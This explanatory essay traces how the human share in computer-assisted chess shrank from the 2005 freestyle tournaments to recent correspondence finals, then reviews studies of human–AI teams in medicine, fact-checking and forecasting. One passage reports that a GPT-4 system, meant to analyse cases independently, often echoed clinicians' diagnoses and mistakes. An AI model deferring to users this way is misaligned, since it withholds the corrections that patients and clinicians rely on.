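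The second game was level for much longer. Hydra offered a draw on move 39. Nickel thought the offer entirely reasonable, but he played on because he felt that spectators of an exhibition would want to see the ending. Three moves later Hydra moved its king to the wrong square. Nickel writes in *Hydra - Hydra* that only 42.Kd3 would have held the draw. In the main line of his analysis, it takes 27 half-moves before both sides have new queens and the draw is clear. Hydra usually searched about 18 half-moves deep in tournament games. It had far more time here, but the error fits the horizon effect. Hydra, playing White, had a lost position when its time ran out on 4 May.

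More time helps an engine less if its evaluation is wrong. In ChessBase's *GM Arno Nickel* (2005), an interview from the day after the freestyle final, Nickel said that deep calculation in quiet positions would not correct a program that had the wrong idea. He said Hydra had been able to search deeper in its games against him than it ever could in a tournament, but had still gone wrong in most of the critical positions.

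Nickel beat a machine with special hardware but lost another match to commercial programs, again with engines at his disposal, which makes it hard to draw a general rule. In early 2005 he was also playing six correspondence games at once against six anonymous engines, and was trailing 1½–3½ with one game unfinished. The engines had attentive human operators, and the rules were vague about how much the operators could contribute. In *Das Fernschach lebt* ("Correspondence chess lives"), Nickel blamed himself for taking unsound risks in pursuit of a big win. He also had about 25 other correspondence games in progress.

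### Did a better process win?

Kasparov drew the best-known conclusion from the freestyle tournament in his 2010 essay. He wrote that Cramton and Stephen were so good at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions that they made up for their opponents' better chess understanding and stronger machines. In his view, weak humans with machines and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, strong humans with machines and an inferior process.

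The winners' account supports part of this, since they had a fixed routine for choosing candidate moves, dividing the work and comparing results. Hydra Scylla's record also suggests that adding a person to a machine is not enough. It had a human operator and twice as many processors as Chimera but scored only half a point more, though its untested software may be the reason.

Kasparov does not describe how the grandmasters worked, and most of the quarter-finalists kept their methods to themselves, so nobody can say that the grandmasters' process was worse. He infers from the amateurs' win that their process was better, but they could have won for other reasons.

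Opening preparation is the most plausible of these explanations, at least for the final. ZackS won one game in that match and drew three, and the win came from a position Stephen had studied at home. Preparation could count as part of the process, and it did take skill with computers. But it is different from coaching an engine during a game, and a grandmaster who chose a better opening that day might have won the match with a worse process.

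Cramton and Stephen also knew more about Dobrov than he knew about them. They stayed anonymous so that opponents would take them seriously, while they could look up years of Dobrov's games under his own name. Dobrov did have their games from earlier in the event, and they believed he had prepared for them in the first game.

Using several engines may also have helped. Different programs make different mistakes, so a disagreement between two of them shows which positions need closer analysis. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) argues that the human in such teams mostly decided which program to follow when they gave conflicting advice, rather than adding chess judgment. This could explain why ZackS finished ahead of Hydra, which had only one program's evaluation of each position. It explains the wins over grandmasters less well, because several grandmaster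 teams also used more than one computer. The move 23.Qe3 does not fit this account either, since nearly all the engines agreed on a different move.

Winning the knockout is weak evidence that ZackS was stronger than its opponents, because a team exactly as strong as each of its opponents would win three matches in a row one time in eight. The earlier stages are better evidence. If ZackS was no stronger than the entrants it met, and half of all games end in draws, its chance of scoring at least 6½ out of 8 in the main event was about 1%. With 43 entrants, somebody would score that well by luck fairly often. But ZackS had also scored 6 out of 7 in the qualifier. Under the same assumptions, the chance of scoring at least 12½ points from all 15 games is about 1 in 6,000, so even with 48 starters, it is unlikely that any of them would do so by luck.

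The field in the qualifier was weaker, and Stephen called the first two rounds of the main event very lucky. Even so, ZackS was almost certainly one of the stronger teams in the tournament, though it is much less certain that it was the strongest.

The server's ratings also suggest that the favourite won, though the result was an enormous upset by the players' personal ratings. In the third game of the final, Playchess listed ZackS at 1936 and Dobrov's account at 1810. Those numbers come from a different pool than USCF ratings, and they measure the play from each account, including any computer help. A lead of 126 points gives an expected score of 67%, or about 2.7 points in four games, and ZackS scored 2½.

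The time limit also helped assisted teams in general. Nickel noted in his interview that Shredder, Fritz and Junior had all got into trouble without human advice, even on strong machines. He thought this would probably not have happened in games of 15 minutes or less, because people need time to contribute anything.

The second PAL/CSS tournament, in spring 2006, gave players 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move. The Hydra team won. The programmer Vasik Rajlich came second, playing with his own engine, Rybka, and Rybka alone came third. The field had about 150 participants, including more than 30 titled players. Nickel reported in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that the organisers would probably return to the longer time limit so that humans could play a more constructive part. This tournament had a shorter time limit, a stronger Hydra and a new engine, so the result does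 not isolate the effect of time. It does show that a good process on cheap computers could not keep beating better machines and software. In later years humans contributed even less to such teams.

### The story as people now tell it

The winners were two players with three computers, four engines and an opening repertoire tested in hundreds of games. Their chess ratings were modest, but probably few people had as much practice with engines as Stephen. In 2018 the writer James Bridle drew the general rule that an average player with an average computer can beat the most sophisticated supercomputer, but nearly every part of that differs from what happened.

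The two amateurs may not have beaten a supercomputer. Neither their account nor ChessBase's reports mention a game between ZackS and either version of Hydra. ZackS finished above both machines in a tournament, which is a weaker result than winning a match against one. The machines lost their points to other assisted teams or engines.

Hydra's one-sided match against Michael Adams, who played without a computer, was a more direct test of a human against the machine. It began two days after the freestyle final, and Adams faced the same 32-processor version that had finished 16th there.

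## How the human share in computer-assisted chess shrank, 2005–2025

The PAL group sponsored seven more freestyle tournaments after 2005. ZackS, the winner of the first tournament, finished 54th of 112 entrants in the sixth, in June 2007. About half of the entrants let their engines play automatically, which was probably a record according to *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007).

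### A lone engine in the sixth tournament

One of these unattended engines, a copy of Rybka called Mission Control running on 32 processors, won the eight-round qualifier with 6½ points and no losses. It searched about 21 half-moves deep on average. About 20 titled players took part, but no grandmaster was among the ten entrants who advanced to the final. Nickel lists five of those ten as engines playing alone.

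The final, three weeks later, had a different result. Each of the ten entrants played every other once, and Rybka's author, Vasik Rajlich, won with 6 points out of 9. His wife Iweta, an international master and an expert on the French Defence, played on his team. Three more entrants counted as assisted teams in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) shared second place with 5½ points. Mission Control came sixth with 4.

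Mission Control's first-round loss to the team Flyingfatman was a case of the horizon effect. Flyingfatman chose a sharp line of the Sicilian Defence and castled on move 21, a fairly new move that took Mission Control out of its opening book. Mission Control kept playing quickly although its king was in danger. On move 24, after a short analysis with an engine, Flyingfatman began an attack that worked only because of a sacrifice on move 30. In Nickel's account, Mission Control's search did not reach that sacrifice until two or three moves later. It then calculated for 11 minutes and resigned shortly afterwards.

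The final standings are weaker evidence about human judgment than this game is. With 28 of the 45 games drawn, luck alone typically moves a nine-game score by about a point, and Mission Control finished only half a point below an even score. Klosterfrau, which tied for second, had a human involved in only two of its nine games. Nickel attributes its result to a strong opening book and to an opponent who ran out of time in a drawish position. In this case at least, an engine with good opening preparation did about as well as a full team.

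The organisers planned longer games for the next tournament, and supporters hoped these would give humans a better chance to contribute. But engines playing alone eventually overtook the assisted teams. In the Ultimate Challenge of 2017, a freestyle event with $20,000 in prizes, an unattended engine, Zor, came first and the best assisted team came third. Freestyle rules let entrants use any hardware, so the result does not prove that the humans added nothing to their engines' play.

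### Judging the moves instead of the results

Each entrant plays only a handful of games in a tournament, but each game contains dozens of moves, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the moves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) compares 850 performances from the eight PAL/CSS tournaments with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. A performance is one entrant's games in one event and contains at least 100 moves. Half of the engine performances came from international computer tournaments and half from matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines against each other.

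Regan had the engine Stockfish 4 analyse the positions to a depth of 19 and used three measures of quality:

- Move agreement is the percentage of moves that match Stockfish's first choice.
- Raw error is the average amount, in pawns, that a move loses by Stockfish's evaluation.
- Scaled error is the same loss, reduced when one side is already ahead. Humans make larger raw errors in such positions, and engines do too, though slightly less so.

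If the two groups had played equally well, freestyle entrants would have taken about half of the top places on each measure. On move agreement, they took 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On both error measures, they took just under half. When Regan added engines from the following five years, freestyle entrants still led on move agreement and remained about even on error.

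The near parity came from the CEGT matches, in which engines made smaller errors than in the other computer events. Those engines had two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle entrants had between 60 and 90 minutes for the game plus 15 to 30 seconds a move. Some of the engines' accuracy may therefore be due to the extra time.

Using an engine as the judge creates a larger problem. Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players had. Regan argues that a weaker judge can still rank players, just as a net that misses most particles can still show which of two bodies of water is denser with them. This works if the judge's mistakes affect both groups equally. But when a person finds a strong move whose point lies beyond Stockfish's search, which is how a human would improve on an engine, the study counts it as a disagreement and perhaps as an error.

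The bias can also favour freestyle. Regan's earlier version of the study used Rybka 3 as the judge, and many of the freestyle teams had used older versions of Rybka, so some of their agreement with the judge may have arisen only because the engines were similar. He repeated the work with Stockfish partly for this reason, since only its ancestor, Glaurung, existed during the tournaments.

The 850 performances are also not all by assisted teams, because every entrant in a PAL/CSS event counts as freestyle, including Mission Control and the others that played automatically. The lead on move agreement is too large to be luck, but it could come from human choices, the use of several engines at once, or better hardware.

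Regan connected his study with *Average Is Over*, a 2013 book by the economist Tyler Cowen. That year Cowen doubted that assisted teams still had much advantage over engines alone, and he did not expect any advantage to last. In 2017 Kasparov told Cowen he was still confident that a team with the right operator could beat the best engine. The result of that year's Ultimate Challenge supports Cowen's view, although one tournament cannot prove that even the best possible operator would fail.

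It is also unclear who the right operator would be. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) found that engines in assisted chess replaced traditional chess skills but made room for new skills in working with the machine. The 2007 qualifier fits this fairly well, since no grandmaster finished in the top ten, though three international masters did. Skill in working with engines can lose its value as the engines improve, and correspondence chess has the longest record for judging whether this happened.

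### Correspondence champions win fewer games

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and its players have days for each move. If humans can add anything to an engine, they should be able to do it here. A world championship final normally has 17 players, each of whom plays 16 games. ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*, *World Championship 29 Final* and *World Championship 30 Final* are official tables of results, and together with the two most recent completed finals they show how the winner's margin shrank:

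| Final | Winning score out of 16 | Games the winner won |
|---|---|---|
| 24th | 11 | 6 |
| 29th | 9½ | 3 |
| 30th | 9 | 2 |
| 32nd (2020–2022) | 9 | 2 |
| 33rd (2022–2025) | 8½, shared by ten players | 1 |

Champions won by much larger margins before engines were useful. Hans Berliner, who later named the horizon effect, won the fifth World Correspondence Chess Championship in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses.

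Individual records changed in the same way. Michael Freeman, a correspondence player with an ICCF rating of 2530, had won about a quarter of more than 500 games. In the forum thread *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* (Freeman, 2021), he reports only two wins since 2017, one of them because of a clerical error. (NNUE is the type of small neural network Stockfish now uses to evaluate positions.) He also writes that many of the stronger players were leaving. If so, the later finals produced fewer wins even though their fields were weaker.

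### What the 32nd champion added

Jon Edwards, an American who has written more than 40 chess books, won the 32nd final. He owned two servers that could examine nearly 100 million positions a second, but in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) he denies that the best computers decided the event. In his view, engines are weakest at long-term planning in positions with fixed pawns, especially just after the opening. When an engine rates several moves almost equally, he thinks a person should choose the one that best fits a plan rather than automatically take the first on the list.

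His clearest example is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12 Edwards put a bishop on d3, which engines rejected because Black could then trap a white knight. But eight half-moves later, White can sacrifice the bishop on h7 and win by force. According to Edwards, an engine starting from the earlier position kept rejecting the move for days. It confirmed the win when started from the position after the sacrifice, but only after a very deep search. He suspects that engines drop lines that look lost early in the analysis.

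Edwards had written a book about this type of bishop sacrifice, so he had a reason to look where the engines did not. Anand reached the same position shortly afterwards and played a different move. This is good evidence that a person once found something that strong players and their engines had missed. However, Edwards writes that he beat Lobanov partly because sanctions kept Russian players from getting powerful computers.

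Edwards also beat Carlos Cruzado Duenas by avoiding an endgame that the engines of the time misjudged. They recommended that he castle as White on move 21 and reach an ending a pawn up. Each side would then have had a queen and one bishop, with the bishops on opposite colours, and Black could have drawn by blocking the dark squares. Edwards instead moved a rook to b5 and reached an ending with rooks and the same bishops, which he won on move 77.

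In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards places both wins before the arrival of engines with neural networks, such as Leela and recent versions of Stockfish. His example from the period since then is a drawn game.

### The 38-move plan

Edwards played that draw in the 32nd final against Sergey Osipov. He chose an opening that kept most pieces on the board and led to a locked pawn structure. Black had pawns on a4 and b6. Edwards wanted to attack the a-pawn with his knight, bishop and queen to force Black to defend it by advancing the b-pawn to b5.

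The rules limited how long Edwards could manoeuvre, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. He kept count on a whiteboard. Black moved a pawn on move 33 and not again until move 71, when the b-pawn advanced. Edwards gives the length of the manoeuvre as 38 moves in one account and 37 in another. Both figures fit, because White made 38 moves between those pawn moves and Black made 37.

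That is 75 half-moves, more than three times the average depth of Mission Control's search in 2007. Engines were much stronger by 2020, but they still gave no guidance here. According to Edwards's notes, which jacksontomas reposted in *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*, engines put White about 0.3 of a pawn ahead and gave every candidate move the same evaluation. A person had to come up with the plan, but could use an engine to check the position at the end of it.

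Edwards next wanted to force the same pawn to b4 and then b3. He would then move his king to safety, put both rooks on the g-file and advance the g-pawn. He confirmed with his engines that this target position was winning. But he estimated that getting the pawn to b4 would take more than 50 moves, so he opened the position by other means. The game ended in a draw on move 119, after he had spent thousands of hours on it.

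The game shows that a person can follow a plan well beyond an engine's horizon, but the plan may not have brought White closer to winning. Osipov made the pawn move that Edwards wanted and still drew, and Edwards found no win afterwards. An engine playing White alone might have shuffled its pieces without a plan, but it would probably have drawn too.

### How many games did anyone win?

Published counts of the draws in the 32nd final differ because people leave out different games. Steffen Bock of Germany drew three games and resigned the other thirteen. On the day Bock resigned, Francisco Pessoa of Portugal resigned a level position against his countryman Horácio Neto. Pessoa had already drawn with Bock, so he had gained nothing from Bock's resignations. The official table counts all these resignations as wins for the opponents. *32nd iccf wc statistics*, a forum post, gives the totals with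 and without Bock.

| Games counted | Total | Draws | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 136 | 119 | 17 |
| Without Bock's games | 120 | 116 | 4 |
| Also without Pessoa's resignation | 119 | 116 | 3 |

The official number of draws is 119, but *Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023), a blog post by a senior international master of correspondence chess, gives 119 as the number of real results.

Two of the three remaining wins came from single-move blunders. Edwards's opponent Miroslav Michálek entered the wrong move and lost a piece, and Thomas Schwetlick allowed a checkmate in an otherwise even position. Only Osipov's win, also against Schwetlick, came from better play over a whole game. Edwards became champion with two wins in the final, against Michálek and Bock, neither by outplaying his opponent.

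Four players tied with 9 points. The tie-break added the scores of the opponents each had beaten, plus half the scores of those they had drawn with. All four had beaten Bock. The other player Edwards beat finished with 8 points, while the others his three rivals beat finished with 7½, so his tie-break score was 68.25 and theirs was 68.

### A title decided by a death

The next final, the 33rd, began in November 2022 and ended on 11 August 2025, with 126 draws and ten wins. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) explains that all ten wins resulted from the death of Aleksandr Dronov, who had won the 29th final. The ten players who received a point from him had drawn all their other games, and they shared the title. The other six had drawn with Dronov and so missed a share.

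Three of the ten champions were Russian. Edwards had blamed poor hardware for Russian players' weak result in a team event, but if these three had the same disadvantage, it did not make any of them lose a game in almost three years.

The 34th final began on 20 December 2024 with only 15 players, because the federation could not find 17 qualified players who wanted to take part. When Tani (2026) wrote *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, about 57 of the 105 games (54%) had finished, all in draws. Even so, entries across the stages of the championship were stable, and entries for the preliminaries had risen by almost 23% in a year.

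### Why a draw can hide a difference

The humans may still contribute something that these results don't show. Most specialists believe, although nobody has proved, that perfect chess is a draw. If it is, a stronger player cannot win unless the opponent makes a large enough mistake. In the thread in which Freeman wrote, Larry Kaufman, who has long worked on chess engines, estimated White's opening advantage at about a fifth of a pawn, which is much less than a win requires.

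Correspondence finals could end in draws whether or not the humans improved the engines' moves. Suppose, using invented figures, that a player has to give away a full pawn's worth of advantage to lose. If an engine alone gives away 0.3 of a pawn per game and the same engine with a skilled human gives away 0.1, the assisted team plays better chess, but every game between the two is still a draw.

The draws limit how much any improvement can affect the score. If 126 games produce no win on the board, the true win rate is probably below about 2.4% per game, assuming the games are alike and independent. A player who won 2.4% of games and drew the rest would score 51.2%, equivalent to a lead of about 8 Elo points, so by that measure the finalists were almost equal.

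The finalists were almost equal, though, and all of them were humans with engines. No engine plays unattended in a final, so if every finalist improved on an engine's play by the same amount, the table would not show it.

*Stockfish vs. Stockfish* comes closer to the missing comparison. Its writer says that he and Stockfish would have virtually no chance of winning from a sound opening against a player rated 1200 who let Stockfish approve every move. His four games over two seasons of a British competition were all draws, including two against an opponent rated 1650 over the board. These results fit his view, but four games are too few to prove much.

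Edwards disagrees, and challenges anyone who thinks they could draw against a correspondence master by using Stockfish on a laptop to prove it. Freeman is mostly pessimistic, but mentions one recent exception to the usual draws, an ICCF game that the Indian grandmaster Krishnan Sasikiran won with moves the engines had not selected.

Some players have tried to get more information from draws, which Nickel puts at around 98% of games in many events. Nickel helped to set up a tournament with 13 players and 78 games that began on 15 November 2025. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) describes it as a test of a scoring system by the Slovenian physicist Venceslav Rutar. A win counts 5–0, a draw in which one side has more material 3–1, and an equal draw 2–2. This may separate players who would otherwise tie, but extra material in a drawn ending does not always reflect better play, and the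 test still compares assisted teams only with each other.

### A trial that could settle it

Testing the claim that humans still add something would require a match between human-computer teams and unattended engines. Both sides would use the same engines and the same total computing, including analysis done before the game. Otherwise a team could win just because its servers had run longer.

The games would have to start from positions in which one side is already close to winning, so that small errors can change the result. Each competitor would play every position once with White and once with Black to cancel the advantage. Uneven positions do produce wins, even among players with engines. Freeman still won about a quarter of his correspondence games in Chess960, where the pieces start in a random order, and he attributes this to the uneven starting positions.

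If the organisers kept the starting positions secret until play began, the match would measure what people add during the game. A separate set of games with positions announced in advance would measure what they add through preparation. Much of the best evidence of a human contribution, from ZackS to Edwards, comes from preparation.

A fair test would also give the engines an automated version of the team's method. A simple program can play out several promising lines, restart the search at the end of each and compare different engines' evaluations. If a team beats one engine running a single search but not this program, its advantage came from a procedure that needs no human.

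If half the games were drawn, such a trial would require about 400 games to have an 80% chance of detecting a team whose true score was 55%, a lead of 35 Elo points, and about 2,500 games if the true score was 52%. The 136 games of the 32nd correspondence final took 28 months. Games of an hour or two would be much quicker to collect, but they would leave people little time for the kind of planning that Edwards considers their main contribution.

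## Human–machine teams outside chess

In correspondence chess finals, assisted teams play only each other, so the results cannot show whether a team plays better than its engine alone. In medicine, fact-checking and forecasting, researchers have scored people, AI systems and teams on the same tasks. The teams usually beat people working alone but much less often beat the better of their two members, which is the comparison that matters if either member could do the job alone.

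### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A person reviews the answers and changes 12. Five changes correct errors and seven make right answers wrong, so the team scores 90 + 5 − 7 = 88, two fewer than the AI alone. Such a team outscores its AI only if the person corrects more answers than they spoil.

The person in this example is fairly good at spotting the AI's errors. Twelve random overrides would have caught about one error, and this person's twelve caught five. That was still too few, because the AI gave nine correct answers for every wrong one.

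The condition also works as a formula. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, and the person overrides a share r of its errors and a share s of its correct answers, the team gains when

(1 − a) × r > a × s, or r/s > a/(1 − a)

To improve on an AI that is right 90% of the time, a person must be more than nine times as likely to override an error as a correct answer. The person in the example overrides 5 of 10 errors and 7 of 90 correct answers, a ratio of only 6.4 between the two rates. The required ratio is 1.5 for an AI that is right 60% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. A person who improves on one model's results may therefore worsen those of a more accurate successor, even if the person's judgment has not changed.

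### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 effects from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they expressed each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 worse).

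That average combines two opposite results. Teams outperformed the human alone by 0.46 when the human was the stronger member, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

One of the experiments found both results with the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and teams 69%, four points below the AI alone. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and teams 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

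The type of task mattered too. Teams lost 0.27 in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, but gained 0.19 in creative tasks such as writing text or making images. The creative gain is estimated from 34 effects and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Teams may have done better in creative tasks because these contain routine parts that a person can hand to the AI. In the decision tasks, the person and the AI usually each made the whole decision, and the person made the final choice. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

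These experiments mostly tested older systems, such as image classifiers, rather than chatbots. In October 2026 the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone) published an update in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They gathered 1,955 effects from 420 papers, but only 171 of the effects, under 9%, included a score for the AI alone. In those, teams did 0.35 worse than the better member, or 0.20 worse without outlying experiments. Teams that divided the work did better, though that analysis was exploratory.

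The update also has weaknesses. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so the results lag behind the newest models.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams. If a person and an AI are equally good, one of them will still score higher by luck in a small experiment, and the team then has to beat the lucky score. This could explain part of a small average loss, but it is a poor explanation for the large losses when the AI was clearly stronger.

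### Fifty physicians and GPT-4

Access to a strong model may hardly change a physician's work. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues recruited 50 American physicians in late 2023 and gave a random half GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Both groups could use Google and medical reference works. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Nobody had published the cases, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

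For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders awarded points for every part without knowing which group an answer came from. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, points out that this range excludes a large benefit but not a modest one.

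GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. In the trial, it scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians without AI, but that estimate comes from only three runs through six cases, and its confidence interval is 2 to 30 points.

Some conditions favoured the model. The researchers had refined its prompt over several attempts, while nine of the 25 physicians with access had used the chatbot at most once before. Clinicians had also selected and summarised the facts in each case, which is a large part of a physician's job. The scoring rewarded complete written answers, which probably suited a program that writes quickly better than it suited a physician trying to finish six cases in an hour.

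The trial did not test why physicians gained so little from a model that scored so well. They may have asked it poor questions or held on to their first impressions.

### Changing the way physicians work with the model

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up trial, used the same cases and scoring to test whether a better procedure would help. It gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The clinician and the model each analysed the case. The model then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis.

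Clinicians who saw the model's analysis first averaged 85%. Those who wrote their own answers first averaged 75% before they consulted the model and 82% afterwards. The model alone averaged 87% on the 30 answers that Everett and colleagues sampled for grading, which was not significantly different from the team scores. The new procedure closed most of the gap between clinicians and the model, but there was no evidence in the trial that a team beat the model.

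When the clinician went first, the model was supposed to analyse the case independently, but it often repeated what the clinician had written, including any mistakes it should have corrected. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first.

In a trial of treatment decisions with 92 physicians, those using GPT-4 also did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, which reported the trial, found that they scored higher than physicians without GPT-4 but took longer.

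### Where a team loses its points

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to apply the override arithmetic to real decisions. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw an AI system's answer with the passages it cited, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with the AI's help.

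The published counts also imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians' final answers compare with the AI's as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

The physicians corrected 31 of the AI's errors but spoiled 67 of its correct answers, a net loss of 36. They were about 3.2 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but with this AI they needed to be 7 times as likely to break even.

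In 61 of the 67 spoiled cases, the physician started with a wrong answer and did not adopt the AI's correct one. Physicians also made the opposite mistake of trusting the AI too much. They gave up a correct answer 17 times when the AI was wrong, and in 15 of those cases they thought a cited passage supported the AI's answer. Switching to the AI's wrong answer only brings the team down to the AI's level, while ignoring its correct advice makes the team do worse than the AI alone.

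The selection of questions favoured the AI, because the study left out those for which the system had not found enough evidence. But the system ran on Llama-4 Scout, which was far from the strongest model available. With GPT-5, the same system scored 93% on a larger set of such questions. The physicians would have needed a ratio of about 13 to improve on that.

Radiologists have also given an AI too little weight. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, an AI beat 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, yet using it did not raise their average accuracy. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a remedy from Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study. The AI would handle the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would handle the rest.

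### Teams that beat both members

Dividing cases by the AI's confidence has worked in fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the AI's verdict on a claim stood if its confidence was high enough, and a majority vote of human raters decided the rest. With the best confidence threshold, the combination was right on 90.4% of claims, about 3% better than the AI alone.

This arrangement is less demanding for people than reviewing everything, because they cannot spoil the AI's confident answers and only have to be more accurate than the AI where its confidence is low. Giving the raters search results and evidence from the AI raised the score only to 90.7%. The raters did worse when they saw everything the AI produced, including its verdict and confidence.

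A team can also combine its members' answers with a formula. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians had entered more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, produced lists for the same cases. The formula gave more points to diagnoses ranked higher on a list and more weight to sources that had been accurate on other cases.

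In an example of the method with invented weights, the model's first choice gets 1 point, a physician's first choice gets 0.6, and a second choice gets half as much as a first. The model ranks pneumonia first and heart failure second, which gives them 1 and 0.5 points. If a physician ranks heart failure first, its total rises to 1.1 and it wins. If the physician instead names a diagnosis that the model did not list, that diagnosis gets 0.6 and pneumonia still wins. Two physicians who agree on the unlisted diagnosis would give it 1.2 points and overrule the model. One physician can therefore change the result only by choosing a diagnosis that the model also listed.

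Adding even one physician to a model made the diagnoses more accurate, although four of the five models did better than the average physician. Groups that combined physicians and models also did better than groups of only physicians or only models.

The gain came from physicians and models making different errors. The models' lists omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about forecasting: a weaker forecaster with different errors can add more than a stronger one who repeats what the group already knows.

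This is good evidence that mixed teams could beat the models of 2024. Those models missed the diagnosis in at least a third of cases, which left physicians many errors to correct. As models improve, physicians will have less to add, unless they remain good at the cases the models get wrong.

A newer but weaker example comes from ultrasound scans of fetal brains. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* reports 97% accuracy for the AI, 96.8% for senior clinicians and 98.1% for the two combined with equal weight. With 100 test cases, the team's lead over the AI is about one scan, and the figures do not all come from the same set of images.

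It seems uncommon for human–machine teams in health care to do better than both the human alone and the machine alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an analysis of 52 studies in which teams did so less often than expected. According to the medical information service epocrates, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues predicted in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone would soon do better than physicians or physician-led teams at five basic mental tasks in medicine.

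This is a forecast, and most of the evidence so far comes from written cases and stored images. In one of the first randomised trials in real primary care, an AI support tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

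### Forecasting with and without people

Forecasts are easier to grade than medical reasoning because they can be checked against what happened. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study with 30 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet money on events. The error score was the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. Answering 50% to every question gives a score of 25.

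People without AI averaged 14.7, while four language models working alone averaged 5.5. After the experiment, Ming sorted the 42 people who had a model's help by how they had used it:

| Way of working | People | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |

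The average over all 42 is about 13.6, which is slightly better than people alone and much worse than the models. People who used the model to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

The nine people who reasoned with the model had a lower error than any of the four models, the best of which scored 4.6, and came close to the betting market's 3.5. This is promising but weak evidence that their method works. Their lead over the models' average could be chance (p = 0.06), and the nine scores are not independent because participants discussed the questions in groups of three. These nine also scored much higher than the other assisted forecasters on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have done well with another method. A fair test would assign methods at random, which Ming plans to do where feasible.

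A more accurate forecast can be less useful to a business. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment on retail demand in which fully automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the forecast period was short. It also describes a bakery study in which AI support made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but lowered total sales. A manager who overrode such a forecast and baked more bread might have helped the business despite making the forecast less accurate.

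### Human intervention in AI research

Researchers at AI companies now hand whole tasks to agents, programs that use a language model and software tools to work through many steps. OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that its agents still need significant human steering. It reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

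Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that these tasks "required" an intervention, but OpenAI's figure shows only that one took place. The researcher may have prevented a failure or stepped in when the agent would have succeeded anyway.

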